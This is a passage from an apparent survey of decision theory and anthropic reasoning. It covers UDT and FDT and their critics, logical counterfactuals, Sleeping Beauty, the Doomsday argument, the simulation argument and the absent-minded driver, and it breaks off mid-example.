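Soares and Fallenstein also used examples closer to what an AI might face. In one, a researcher who can predict an AI's behavior from its source code has a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. The AI can stop the virus by paying $100 million, and the researcher will release it only if sure that the AI will pay. A CDT agent would pay once the virus was out, because it would lose less money that way, so the researcher releases it. An agent that chooses the best policy would refuse to pay, so the researcher doesn't release the virus.

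EDT also does badly in a second example. An AI thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest and perfect predictor knows whether the scandal has happened. The predictor asks for $100 million in just two cases: when there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or when there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. Once the AI gets the request, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying, even though paying does nothing to prevent the scandal. An AI that would pay loses $100 million 99.6% of the time and $150 million the rest of the time, an average of $100.2 million. One that would refuse loses $600,000 on average.

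### Two copies that must answer differently

Dai's first version chose one output at a time, for the input the agent had actually received. Dai posted a correction in February 2010. Suppose someone copies you and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

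In the first version, the copy that sees "1" works out what would happen if S returned A on the input "1". That depends on what S returns on "2", and the other copy is working through the same problem with the same code. Neither copy has a reason to prefer A or B. If both break the tie in the same way, such as by alphabetical order, both return A and neither gets anything.

The corrected version, often called UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy first and only then looks at the input. There are four policies:

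| On "1" | On "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The second and third policies are equally good, so both copies can break the tie alphabetically. Each chooses "A on 1, B on 2" and gives the answer that policy assigns to its own number. The drawback is that the number of policies grows very quickly. Two possible outputs and ten possible inputs already give 1,024 policies, and a real agent's inputs would include everything it had ever seen.

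Choosing policies is not enough for every predictor. Soares and Fallenstein changed the virus example so that the researcher has a copy of the AI's original code, from before the AI could rewrite itself. A version of CDT that chooses policies still pays, just as Son-of-CDT takes both boxes when the predictor scanned its code before the rewrite. To refuse, the AI has to suppose that its algorithm returns "refuse" everywhere, including in the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein therefore credited UDT with two separate ideas: choosing whole policies and varying the algorithm's output wherever it appears.

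### Supposing that a computation came out differently

A *logical counterfactual* is the supposition that a fixed computation returns something other than its actual output, and there is no generally accepted account of how to reason about one. Dai's theory relies on a "mathematical intuition" subroutine for this, which Dai did not specify. Yudkowsky similarly left open how to obtain the probabilities that TDT needs for the results of computations, writing that "ask a human mathematician" would do for the moment. Both theories have clear implications when two computations are obviously the same, as they are in most of the worked examples.

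In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein first tried a diagram like TDT's, with a node for each algorithm. They could not say how an agent would recognise its own algorithm in a program written in another language or deliberately scrambled. They also had no rule for how changing one algorithm's output should affect a related algorithm, such as that of an agent with a rough model of the first.

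The second attempt replaced the diagram with a search for proofs. The agent has a description of its own algorithm, A(), and of the world, E(), which computes an outcome. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and each action a, it checks whether the standard axioms of arithmetic prove this sentence:

If A() = a, then E() = o.

The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the best payoff, then the next best, and so on, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, there is no proof that either action leads to the best payoff, 3, because the copy always makes the same move. There is a proof that cooperating leads to 2, so the agent cooperates. Nobody has to point out the copy to the agent, because the copy's move is already part of the proof.

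This approach can go badly wrong because in logic a false statement implies anything. Suppose you use it to find the best action for a program that always returns Low, when High would lead to an outcome of 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1. The axioms prove that the program does not return Med, so they also prove "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3". If the search reaches Med before High, it picks Med.

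An agent that searches for proofs about itself avoids this problem. If one could prove from the axioms that the agent would not take a certain action, one could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent would then have to take that action, which would contradict the proof, or take another action that does lead to the best outcome. So a proof-searching agent gets the best outcome it can prove it will get. But the definition requires a device that can tell whether a proof exists, which no computer can do in general, and it covers only worlds without chance. Soares and Fallenstein were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

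### An agent that can simulate its predictor

The computer scientist Gary Drescher found a version of Newcomb's problem in which UDT does badly because the agent is too well informed. The predictor has little computing power. It knows that the agent runs UDT, but it cannot simulate the agent and has to forecast the choice by general reasoning. The agent has plenty of computing power and can simulate the predictor in full. The reasoning goes like this:

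1. The agent runs the simulation and learns what the predictor has forecast.
2. The forecast is now a settled fact for the agent, equally certain whichever output it considers.
3. With the contents of the opaque box settled, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can follow steps 1 to 3 without running anything. It forecasts "both boxes" and leaves the opaque box empty.

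The agent gets $1,000, while a weaker agent that could not run the simulation might well have got $1,000,000. Soares and Fallenstein saw a similar danger for their proof-searching agent. If other agents are searching for proofs about it, its axioms may be too weak for it to find the proofs it needs.

Choosing a whole policy in advance does not obviously help, because the agent works out the damaging information from the predictor's code, which it had from the start, rather than receiving it as an input. A natural fix is for the agent to choose its policy before it works out certain mathematical facts, much as UDT chooses before seeing how the coin landed. Researchers call this *logical updatelessness*. It requires specifying which facts the agent should ignore and how it could compare policies sensibly without them.

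### Functional decision theory

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) restated these ideas for academic philosophers. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of its decision function would lead to the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between an agent and an accurate simulation of it *subjunctive dependence*. Both compute the same function, so both would behave differently if that function had a different output, although neither affects the other.

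In notation that the philosopher William MacAskill later used, FDT ranks an action A by a sum like those for EDT and CDT:

FDT: F(A) = Σ P(S † A) × U(A and S)

P(S † A) is the agent's credence that S would hold if its algorithm returned A. Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to calculate this probability, so the unsolved part of TDT and UDT remains unsolved in the new theory.

They argued for FDT mainly on the grounds that its followers would end up better off. A favourite case is Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in the desert, and a selfish driver who is very good at reading faces offers you a lift if you will pay $100 in town. By the time you reach town, paying gains you nothing. CDT and EDT agents would refuse to pay at that point, so the driver leaves them behind, whereas FDT agents would pay and so get the lift.

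Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended resubmission after major revisions. The editors rejected it because it had already been through a round of revisions and still had serious problems. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) later presented FDT to an academic audience in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

### The objections to FDT

Schwarz published a version of the referee report as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He imagined a blackmailer who can ruin you and wants a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people very well but not perfectly, and you will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz called this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from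 premises the other accepts.

Schwarz also questioned whether FDT agents do better. Anyone who has already received a blackmailer's demand does much better by paying, so FDT agents do better only if you also count the demands they never receive. Schwarz agreed that an engineer who wanted to build a successful agent might count those, but thought the engineer could instead change what the agent wants. A CDT agent that is proud enough to hate giving in will also refuse blackmail, and one that cares about its copy will cooperate with it. This is less help to someone who has already settled on a machine's goals and wants it to pursue them well.

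In another of Schwarz's cases, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than not exist. You believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them, which makes you miserable. A CDT agent in your place has no children and lives happily. But its father followed FDT, and if he had followed CDT instead, the agent would probably never have been born.

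Schwarz added that somebody might decide to punish FDT agents. Defenders of FDT regard such cases as unfair, because somebody could punish the followers of any theory. In his 2009 summary, Yudkowsky had already limited his claims for TDT to problems where the payoff depends on what you decide and not on the algorithm you use to decide it. The restriction is reasonable, but it means "FDT agents get more" holds only for a certain class of problems, and that class needs a definition.

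MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argued the first of Schwarz's points with a harsher case. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying she expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what you did.

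FDT recommends the left box. Judged as a policy, taking the left box carries a 1 in 10²⁴ risk of death, while taking the right box costs $100 almost every time. The left box is therefore the better policy unless you value your life at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill answered that you can see the bomb, and that on any plausible theory you should take the better option when you know exactly what each will bring. Defenders correctly reply that an agent who takes the left box will almost never see a bomb there, but the case is about what you should do if you are the exception. The disagreement is much the same as in the counterfactual mugging, except that the agent now faces a painful death instead of a loss of money.

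MacAskill's other objections concern the idea of running the same algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and a predictor bases her prediction on your nationality. She is not running anything like your algorithm, so FDT apparently recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill thought that most realistic predictors would work this way. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, suggested that FDT's supporters could just accept this result. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, since people who favour one box do not usually care how the predictor works.

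He also thought the theory would make implausible jumps. In a series of predictors ranging from a simple physical process to a full simulation of you, FDT's advice would at some point switch from two boxes to one because of a tiny change in the machinery. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper partly answers this by letting the agent be uncertain whether the predictor's computation matches its own. If your credence is r that the forecast always matches your output, and otherwise your choice makes no difference to the box, then taking one box gains 1,000,000r − 1,000 dollars more on average than taking both, so it is better if r is above 0.1%. The advice still switches, but at a point where the two options are equally good, as EDT's does at an accuracy of 50.05%.

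That answer assumes there is a fact for the agent to be uncertain about, which MacAskill denied. He described a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It runs the same algorithm as ours if the foreigners use the sign to mean "positive", but a different one if they read it as we do. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct. He argued that the same is true of an agent and its predictor, so that FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of how to read the symbols. This is probably the most serious of the objections, because it applies even in the simplest case, where the predictor simulates the agent exactly. A defender of FDT would need a theory of when two physical systems run the same algorithm, and MacAskill noted that most existing theories allow one system to run very many algorithms at once.

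### Dai's second thoughts

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai wrote that MIRI had perhaps presented FDT too much as a clear advance, and that more philosophers might have been interested if MIRI had presented it as evidence that decision theory was harder than anyone had realised. Dai was no longer sure that UDT was even on the right track, and had mostly stopped working on it. In the later discussion, Dai called the remark about MIRI probably unfair, since UDT had looked like a clear advance at first and nobody had known its problems would stay open so long.

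The post listed seven problems that Dai believed nobody had definitively solved. One was logical counterfactuals. Another combined logical updatelessness with the danger that agents will race to commit themselves before they have thought about what the others will do. UDT also assumes that an agent can read its own source code, which humans cannot do. Its utility function covers whole world histories, so it cannot represent an agent that cares specially about being this copy rather than another, as people seem to. Dai was also unsure about UDT's treatment of anthropic questions as questions of preference, and found game theory between UDT agents more confusing than anything CDT agents have to deal with.

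The remaining problem goes back to an example Dai posted in 2009 under Yudkowsky's summary of TDT. Two TDT programs and one program of your choice take part in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega pairs them at random, and no program knows which of the others it is facing. Two players who cooperate get 5 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. Suppose you enter a CDT program. Each TDT program calculates that cooperating is worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 0 = 2.5, while defecting is worth 1, because the other TDT program would defect as well. So both cooperate, and your CDT program defects and gets 6, whereas a TDT program in its place would have got 5.

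Yudkowsky replied in 2009 that this was outside the class of problems TDT was meant for. Dai still found it puzzling, because one of the main arguments for UDT was that agents following other theories would want to become more like UDT agents, whereas here a CDT agent has good reason to stay as it is.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who studies agents with the mathematics of learning theory, disagreed that most of the list was wide open. She thought progress in her field supported the intuition behind UDT, but that no attempt to formalise it had been right. In her model of games, agents first demand the most they could get, then gradually lower their demands until some group can guarantee its members what they ask. How much an agent gets depends partly on its prior, which affects how fast it lowers its demands, and no prior is best against every opponent.

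Kosoy argued that every theory will face something like Dai's puzzle. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Any sensible theory swerves if the other driver is replaced by a rock. When an ideal theory plays against itself, the result should be symmetrical, for example with a coin toss to decide who swerves. The rock therefore does better against the ideal theory than the ideal theory does against itself, but nobody thinks this is a reason to prefer a theory that never swerves.

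Dai answered that a rock is not a decision theory, whereas a CDT agent has to consider whether to change. Kosoy then worked through that case in more detail, withdrew some of her earlier claims as confused, and concluded that at least one version of her agent would do no worse than CDT there. Her agents can never prefer that a computation not run, even if the computation is somebody's suffering, and she called this a more serious problem for applying her approach to people. Dai found her account of the game plausible if the mathematics works out, but still thought most of the seven problems were wide open.

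## What to believe when you do not know which observer you are

An agent that follows UDT never has to decide how likely it is to be one copy rather than another, because it only compares policies. Philosophers had mostly tried to work out that probability. Two general rules for assigning it produce the two sets of numbers, A and B, in Dai's copying puzzle. The same rules bear on how soon humanity is likely to die out, whether we live in a computer simulation, and whether the evolution of human intelligence shows that engineers can build artificial intelligence.

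### Evidence that needs an observer

If your net can't hold fish shorter than six inches, a catch of a hundred longer fish gives you no evidence about whether there are smaller ones. *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom, 2002) uses this example, from the physicist Arthur Eddington, to introduce *observation selection effects*, which are biases that arise because somebody has to exist, in a suitable place, to make an observation.

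Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but this is poor evidence that it evolves on most Earth-like planets. However rarely it evolves, everyone who asks the question will come from a planet where it did. Even asking every intelligent being in the universe wouldn't help, because they would all report that intelligent life had evolved on their planet too.

The cosmologist Brandon Carter coined the term *anthropic principle* in 1974 to guide reasoning under selection effects. He came to regret the name because the point concerns observers of any kind, not only humans. Other writers later formulated more than thirty "anthropic principles", some of which had little to do with selection effects.

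Bostrom wanted a rule exact enough to test scientific theories with. Some cosmologists think the universe is so large that every possible observation occurs somewhere, if only in a brain that forms by chance. A review of *Anthropic Bias* gives the example of a brain produced by a black hole. Every such theory predicts that somebody sees what you see, so the fact that somebody sees it can't count against any of them. To get evidence from what you see, you have to ask how likely it was that you, in particular, would see it.

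### Two ways to share out credence

Under the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were a random pick from the observers who actually exist in your reference class. Suppose you are one of a hundred prisoners in separate cells, ninety painted blue on the outside and ten red, and you can't see the outside of yours. Under SSA, your credence that it is blue should be 90%. If every prisoner bets on blue, ninety of them win.

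Under the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might exist. This makes no difference in the prison, because the number of prisoners is fixed at a hundred. The rules give different answers when you don't know how many observers there are.

Both start with the ordinary probability of each way the world might be, ignoring the fact that you exist. Under SSA, you divide each world's probability equally among the observers in it who belong to your reference class. Under SIA, you give each observer the full probability of their world, then scale all the numbers down until they add to 1. A world with twice as many observers therefore gets twice the weight. (Bostrom used "SIA" for the extra weight alone, which one could add to SSA. Most later writers use it for the combination.)

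### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) presents the best-known test case. On Sunday, researchers tell Beauty that they will put her to sleep and wake her briefly on Monday. A fair coin determines what happens next. If it lands heads, she sleeps until the experiment ends. If it lands tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget Monday, and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin lands heads?

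Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, worked out the probabilities under both rules, treating each awakening as a separate observer. The columns headed "once told" give her credences after she learns that it is Monday and updates:

| Situation | SSA, on waking | SSA, once told | SIA, on waking | SIA, once told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Monday | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
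| Tails, Monday | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tails, Tuesday | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

So the probability of heads on waking is 1/2 under SSA and 1/3 under SIA. With heads and tails swapped, the SSA columns match set A in Dai's puzzle, and the SIA columns match set B.

Elga argued for 1/3 without assuming SIA:

1. Suppose Beauty learns that the coin landed tails. Waking on Monday and waking on Tuesday feel exactly the same, so she should give them equal credence. "Tails, Monday" and "Tails, Tuesday" must therefore have been equally likely all along.
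2. The researchers wake her on Monday in any case, so they may as well toss the coin after that. If she learns that it is Monday, she is wondering about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So "Heads, Monday" and "Tails, Monday" must also have been equally likely.
3. All three situations are equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/3.

David Lewis replied in 2001 that Beauty learns nothing relevant when she wakes. She was sure on Sunday that she would wake up, and her credence in heads was 1/2, so it should still be 1/2. On this view, learning that it is Monday raises her credence in heads to 2/3, even if the researchers have not tossed the coin yet.

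Elga's answer also has an odd consequence. On Sunday, Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads and knows that on Monday it will be 1/3, although she expects no new information or mental lapse before then. Many philosophers had thought that if you know what you will rationally believe tomorrow, you should believe it today. Elga accepted that this principle fails here. Once Beauty has been woken, the date becomes relevant to her credence in heads, which it was not on Sunday, because she could be awake on Tuesday only if the coin landed tails.

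Armstrong pointed out that three attractive ideas conflict: Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes, she should assign it 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and she should update in the ordinary way. *Thirders* like Elga give up the first idea, and *halfers* like Lewis give up the second. *Double halfers* give up the third and assign 1/2 both times.

Repeating the experiment doesn't settle what probability Beauty should assign to heads. In a thousand runs, she wakes about 500 times after heads and 1,000 times after tails. The coin lands heads in half of the runs, but only a third of her awakenings follow heads, and the dispute is about whether to count runs or awakenings. Armstrong concluded that one should ask what Beauty ought to do instead of what probability she should assign.

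Bostrom tried to reconcile the two answers. He thought 1/2 was right if there is only one run and nobody else is in Beauty's reference class. If there are many runs, and she counts the awakenings in all of them, SSA itself gives about 1/3, because about a third of those awakenings follow heads. The drawback is that her credence about one coin then depends on whether researchers are running the same experiment on other people.

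### The Doomsday argument

Carter was also the first to think of the Doomsday argument, but he never published it. Leslie published it in 1989. The idea is easiest to see with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball from it at random, and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten with the small urn and one in a million with the large one, so you should be 99.999% sure that the urn is the small one.

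Now treat your place in the order of human births as the number on the ball. Bostrom put this at about 60 billion. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. After considering nuclear war, asteroids and other dangers, you give the smaller total a probability of 5%. Under SSA, your chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. Bayes' rule then gives

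P(small | your rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) / (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion) ≈ 98%

Your exact rank doesn't matter here, as long as it is below 200 billion. The conclusion comes from the thousandfold difference between the totals.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a simpler version in 1993. If you observe something at a random point in its existence, there is a 95% chance that its remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and it fell twenty years later, within the range his formula gives. If 60 billion people have been born so far, the formula gives a 95% chance of between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more births. Bostrom objected that the formula leaves out everything else you know. For example, someone who plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not expect it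 to last thousands of years.

Leslie's version accounts for such knowledge through the 5%, and he stressed that the argument only changes probabilities. If you start out sure enough that humanity will last, you will still believe it afterwards. He also hoped people would respond by working to reduce the dangers. A smaller total number of humans need not mean a catastrophe, because the population might shrink, or our descendants might change so much that they no longer belong in our reference class.

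The doomsday argument would have badly misled a Cro-Magnon who used it, but this alone does not refute it, because any method based on probability will mislead some of the people who use it. If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, nine out of ten will be right.

SIA provides a much more direct answer. Before you consider your birth rank, the larger total gets a thousand times more weight, because it contains a thousand times as many people whom you might be. Taking your rank into account then removes exactly that factor:

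| | 200 billion people | 200 trillion people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 5% | 95% |
| SSA, with birth rank | 98% | 2% |
| SIA, before birth rank | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| SIA, with birth rank | 5% | 95% |

Several philosophers and physicists found this cancellation in the 1990s.

### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom thought SIA was worse than the problem it was meant to solve, because in most cases nothing offsets the extra probability it gives to worlds with more observers. In his example, physicists in the year 2100 have only two candidates left for a theory of everything. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion trillion trillion. The evidence so far favours neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide. A philosopher tells them not to bother, because under SIA the second theory is already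 a trillion times more likely.

Birth rank doesn't help here, because there may be intelligent species elsewhere, and then nobody knows their place among all the observers in the universe. The possibility of an infinite universe makes the problem worse. If you give any probability above zero to there being infinitely many observers like you, the self-indication assumption (SIA) raises it to 100%.

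Defenders of SIA can accept what the philosopher says. Armstrong explained SIA by imagining many parallel universes, half with heads and half with tails, in which two thirds of Beauty's awakenings happen in tails universes. Similarly, if there were equally many universes of each of the physicists' two kinds, nearly everybody would live in a crowded one, and people who reasoned like the philosopher would nearly always be right. However, only one theory of everything is true, so those other universes need not exist. As for infinity, a commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* replied that the lesson was to be more careful about assigning probabilities to infinite worlds.

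Bostrom also objected to the idea behind SIA. He thought the idea would make sense if a messenger had picked you at random from all possible observers and then checked whether you existed. The messenger might have found that you didn't. You could never have found that out yourself, so it isn't clear that finding that you exist should count as evidence.

### Whom to count

SSA's main difficulty is the reference class. Rocks don't belong in it, and people of the other sex presumably do, but there are many possibilities in between. Bostrom showed that the choice matters, contrary to Leslie's suggestion that one could adjust the prior probabilities to suit it. Suppose you think there is a 25% chance that humanity will die out before 2100, and you are sure that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will last exactly as long as humanity does. You could count yourself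 among all humans or only among people who know about DNA. Fewer people in the second group have lived so far, so counting only them makes early extinction look more likely. You therefore get two different answers for the same event, starting from the same prior.

A broad reference class also gives strange results. Suppose Adam and Eve are the first two people and know that if they have a child, there will eventually be two billion people in total. Adam wants meat without having to hunt, so they firmly decide to have a child unless a wounded deer passes their cave. The ordinary chance of a deer passing is 1 in 10,000. If no deer comes, the chance of being one of the first two people is one in a billion. If a deer does come, that chance is 100%. Under SSA, Adam should therefore be about 99.999% sure that a deer will come.

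Bostrom's first reply was that this doesn't give Adam magical powers. Someone outside the reference class would still put the chance of a deer at 1 in 10,000, and almost certainly no deer would appear. Adam would be one of the unlucky few whom a generally good rule misleads. But Bostrom wanted to avoid the result, so he applied SSA to short stretches of an observer's life, called *observer-moments*, and allowed the reference class to differ from one moment to another.

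He illustrated this with a machine that tosses a coin and then creates people. On heads, it creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails, it creates only a person with a black beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then sees their beard in a mirror. Under ordinary SSA, your credence in heads is 1/2 in the dark and falls to 1/3 after you see a black beard. The Doomsday argument reasons the same way. But suppose that, having seen a black beard, you include in your reference class only moments at which people have seen one. Everyone in that class has seen a black beard however the coin fell, so your credence in heads stays at 1/2. Similarly, if you know that you live early in human history, you can leave distant descendants out of your reference class, which blocks the Doomsday argument.

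This requires giving up ordinary updating. In the dark, you knew that a white beard would prove the coin had landed heads, so seeing a black one ought to make heads less likely. The class also cannot be too narrow. If you counted only people in exactly your state, every theory of a large enough universe would again predict what you see, so you could no longer test such theories.

Bostrom concluded that the choice of reference class is partly subjective, and that the Doomsday argument fails to convince anyone who reasonably prefers a narrower class. The argument is more persuasive against a future with vast numbers of people much like us than against one filled with very different minds. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the problem largely disappears, because adding people to the class makes you a smaller share of it but also gives that world more weight, and the two effects cancel.

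### Extinction and simulation

People who worried about AI wanted to estimate humanity's chances of survival, and SIA seemed to raise that estimate by cancelling the Doomsday argument. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom 2012) described how SIA can also lower it. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something must stop them from spreading. The economist Robin Hanson called this barrier the *Great Filter*. It might come before intelligence evolves, in which case civilisations like ours are rare. Or it might come afterwards, because civilisations destroy themselves or can't travel between the stars. SIA gives more weight to a late filter, because civilisations like ours may then be common. If a late filter implied a million times as many civilisations at our stage, SIA would raise an initial credence of 0.1% in it to 99.9%. A late filter need not be a disaster,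 since civilisations might survive without being able to travel between the stars.

This reasoning assumes that the empty sky we see is real. Bostrom had questioned such assumptions in 2003 with the *simulation argument*, which concludes that at least one of three things is true: nearly all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, nearly all of those that could run them don't, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. This is because, if civilisations do run such simulations on a large scale and the people in them are conscious, simulated people will far outnumber the rest.

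The argument doesn't establish which of the three is true, and the answer depends heavily on the rule you use. Suppose you have 1% credence that there are a million simulated people with experiences like yours for every unsimulated one, and 99% credence that there are none. Under SSA, if you count only people with such experiences, your credence that you are simulated is about 1%. Under SIA, it is about 99.99%, because the unlikely world contains a million times as many people you might be. Shulman and Bostrom noted that even strong evidence against the simulation hypothesis may not outweigh an effect this large.

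### Whether evolution shows that AI is feasible

The researchers also wanted to know when AI might arrive. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for the Singularity Institute, Shulman explained that the date matters because AI by 2100 would affect how people should think about climate change, while AI in the year 3000 would be mostly of theoretical interest.

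The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers had both argued that AI is feasible within this century because evolution produced intelligence blindly. Their argument is vulnerable to the same selection effect as before. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who wonders about it comes from a planet where it evolved.

Under SIA, this objection has almost no force, because a universe where intelligence evolves easily contains up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us as one where it is hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom calculated that, even if all other evidence made the hard case a trillion trillion times more likely, a follower of SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the hard case is false. They recognised that many people would object to settling a question about biology while looking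 at almost no biology.

Under SSA, both hypotheses predict equally well that you will find yourself on a planet with intelligent life, provided the universe is big enough to contain one. You therefore need evidence that the selection effect doesn't explain. The fact that other animals separately evolved some of what intelligence requires is such evidence, because the selection effect guaranteed only that our own ancestors had evolved all of it.

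Several animal lineages evolved sophisticated cognitive abilities separately from ours. Octopuses use tools and have good memories, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, are also very clever. This makes it less likely that memory, learning or tool use was the step in our evolution that required extraordinary luck.

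The evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited nervous systems, which evolved only once on Earth and might have been extremely improbable. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, so the hard step could also lie between a crow and a person. An octopus's way of thinking might not scale up to ours, just as a chess program's doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that, under SSA, the evidence is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve. But the evidence rules out many of the ways it could have been hard, so it should somewhat raise our confidence that AI is feasible.

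Even if intelligence evolves easily, engineers might not be able to copy the process. Simulating every animal brain from a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The K computer, then the fastest in the world, performed 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the task by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. The estimate applies only to rerunning evolution, not to other methods such as training networks on data.

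### Where philosophers stand

According to Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026), most philosophers who have published an answer to Sleeping Beauty are thirders. Halfers remain divided between Lewis's view and double halfing, and new defences of both the thirder and halfer answers still appear.

Schwarz defended Lewis's answer in 2025 with a principle about accuracy, on which Beauty should choose the credences that she expects to be most accurate on average. Ackermans objects that the principle has very counterintuitive consequences, and offers a new argument against Lewis. Suppose Beauty has a dream on both mornings, whatever the coin does, and knows that she is dreaming:

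1. While she dreams, nothing connects the coin with the day. Heads and tails are equally likely, and so are Monday and Tuesday, so each of the four combinations has a probability of 1/4.
2. The researchers wake her. This rules out "Heads, Tuesday", when she would have stayed asleep.
3. The other three combinations are still equally likely, so her credence in heads is now 1/3.

Beauty's credence in heads has to fall below 1/2 as long as she thought "Heads, Tuesday" was possible, even without the exact figure of 1/4. A halfer can reply that she doesn't dream, or that rules of rationality don't apply to sleepers. But it would be strange if the right answer depended on whether she had been dreaming.

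The majority for 1/3 is weaker support for SIA than it may seem. Dreaming Beauty exists on all four possible mornings, and when she wakes she can rule out one of them as the present one. Someone who exists only if the world is crowded could never have wondered beforehand whether they would exist. Bostrom's objection about the messenger therefore applies to the presumptuous philosopher but not to Beauty, so it is consistent to accept 1/3 for her and reject the philosopher's claim about the universe.

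## How copies of one agent should decide

Sleeping Beauty still needs a way to act on her credence, whether it is 1/3 or 1/2. She may face the same choice twice without knowing it, so she has to decide whether to count only the current choice or both. In a 1997 paper about an absent-minded driver, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed how much this matters.

### The absent-minded driver

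A man is driving home on a road with two exits. The first leads to a dangerous area, and taking it is worth 0 to him. The second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

He therefore has to use the same rule at both exits. Always exiting gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1. He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his average payoff is

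4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where he gets 4/3.

Suppose he sets out with that plan and comes to an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 3/5 of the exits he meets are first exits. Counting exits like this is how SIA works. If he uses 3/5 as his credence and recalculates the best rule, he gets an expected payoff of

3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p)

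which is highest at p = 1/3. He now wants to change his plan, although he knew all along that he would come to an exit. A new plan also changes how often he reaches the second exit, and so his credence. The recalculation settles at p = 4/9, which gets him only about 1.19 on average.

The game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied, also in 1997, that a driver at one exit is deciding only what to do there, so he should treat his choice at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit. Continuing is then worth 2 if he is at the first exit and 1 if he is at the second. Weighted by his credence of 3/5 in being at the first and 2/5 in being at the second, continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting is also worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan. The mistaken calculation counted the second exit twice,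 once through his credence that he was there and again through the assumption that a change of rule at the first exit would carry over to the second.

This reply combines CDT with SIA's credences. An agent following UDT reaches 2/3 more directly, by choosing the plan that was best before the trip and keeping to it.

### Twenty copies and one bet

Yudkowsky described a similar conflict in 2009, this time between copies. An experimenter looks up a binary digit of pi that you don't know, so you give 1 and 0 equal credence. The experimenter then makes twenty copies of you, puts each in a green or a red room, and makes the same offer to every copy in a green room. If they all accept, each of them gets $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all the copies.

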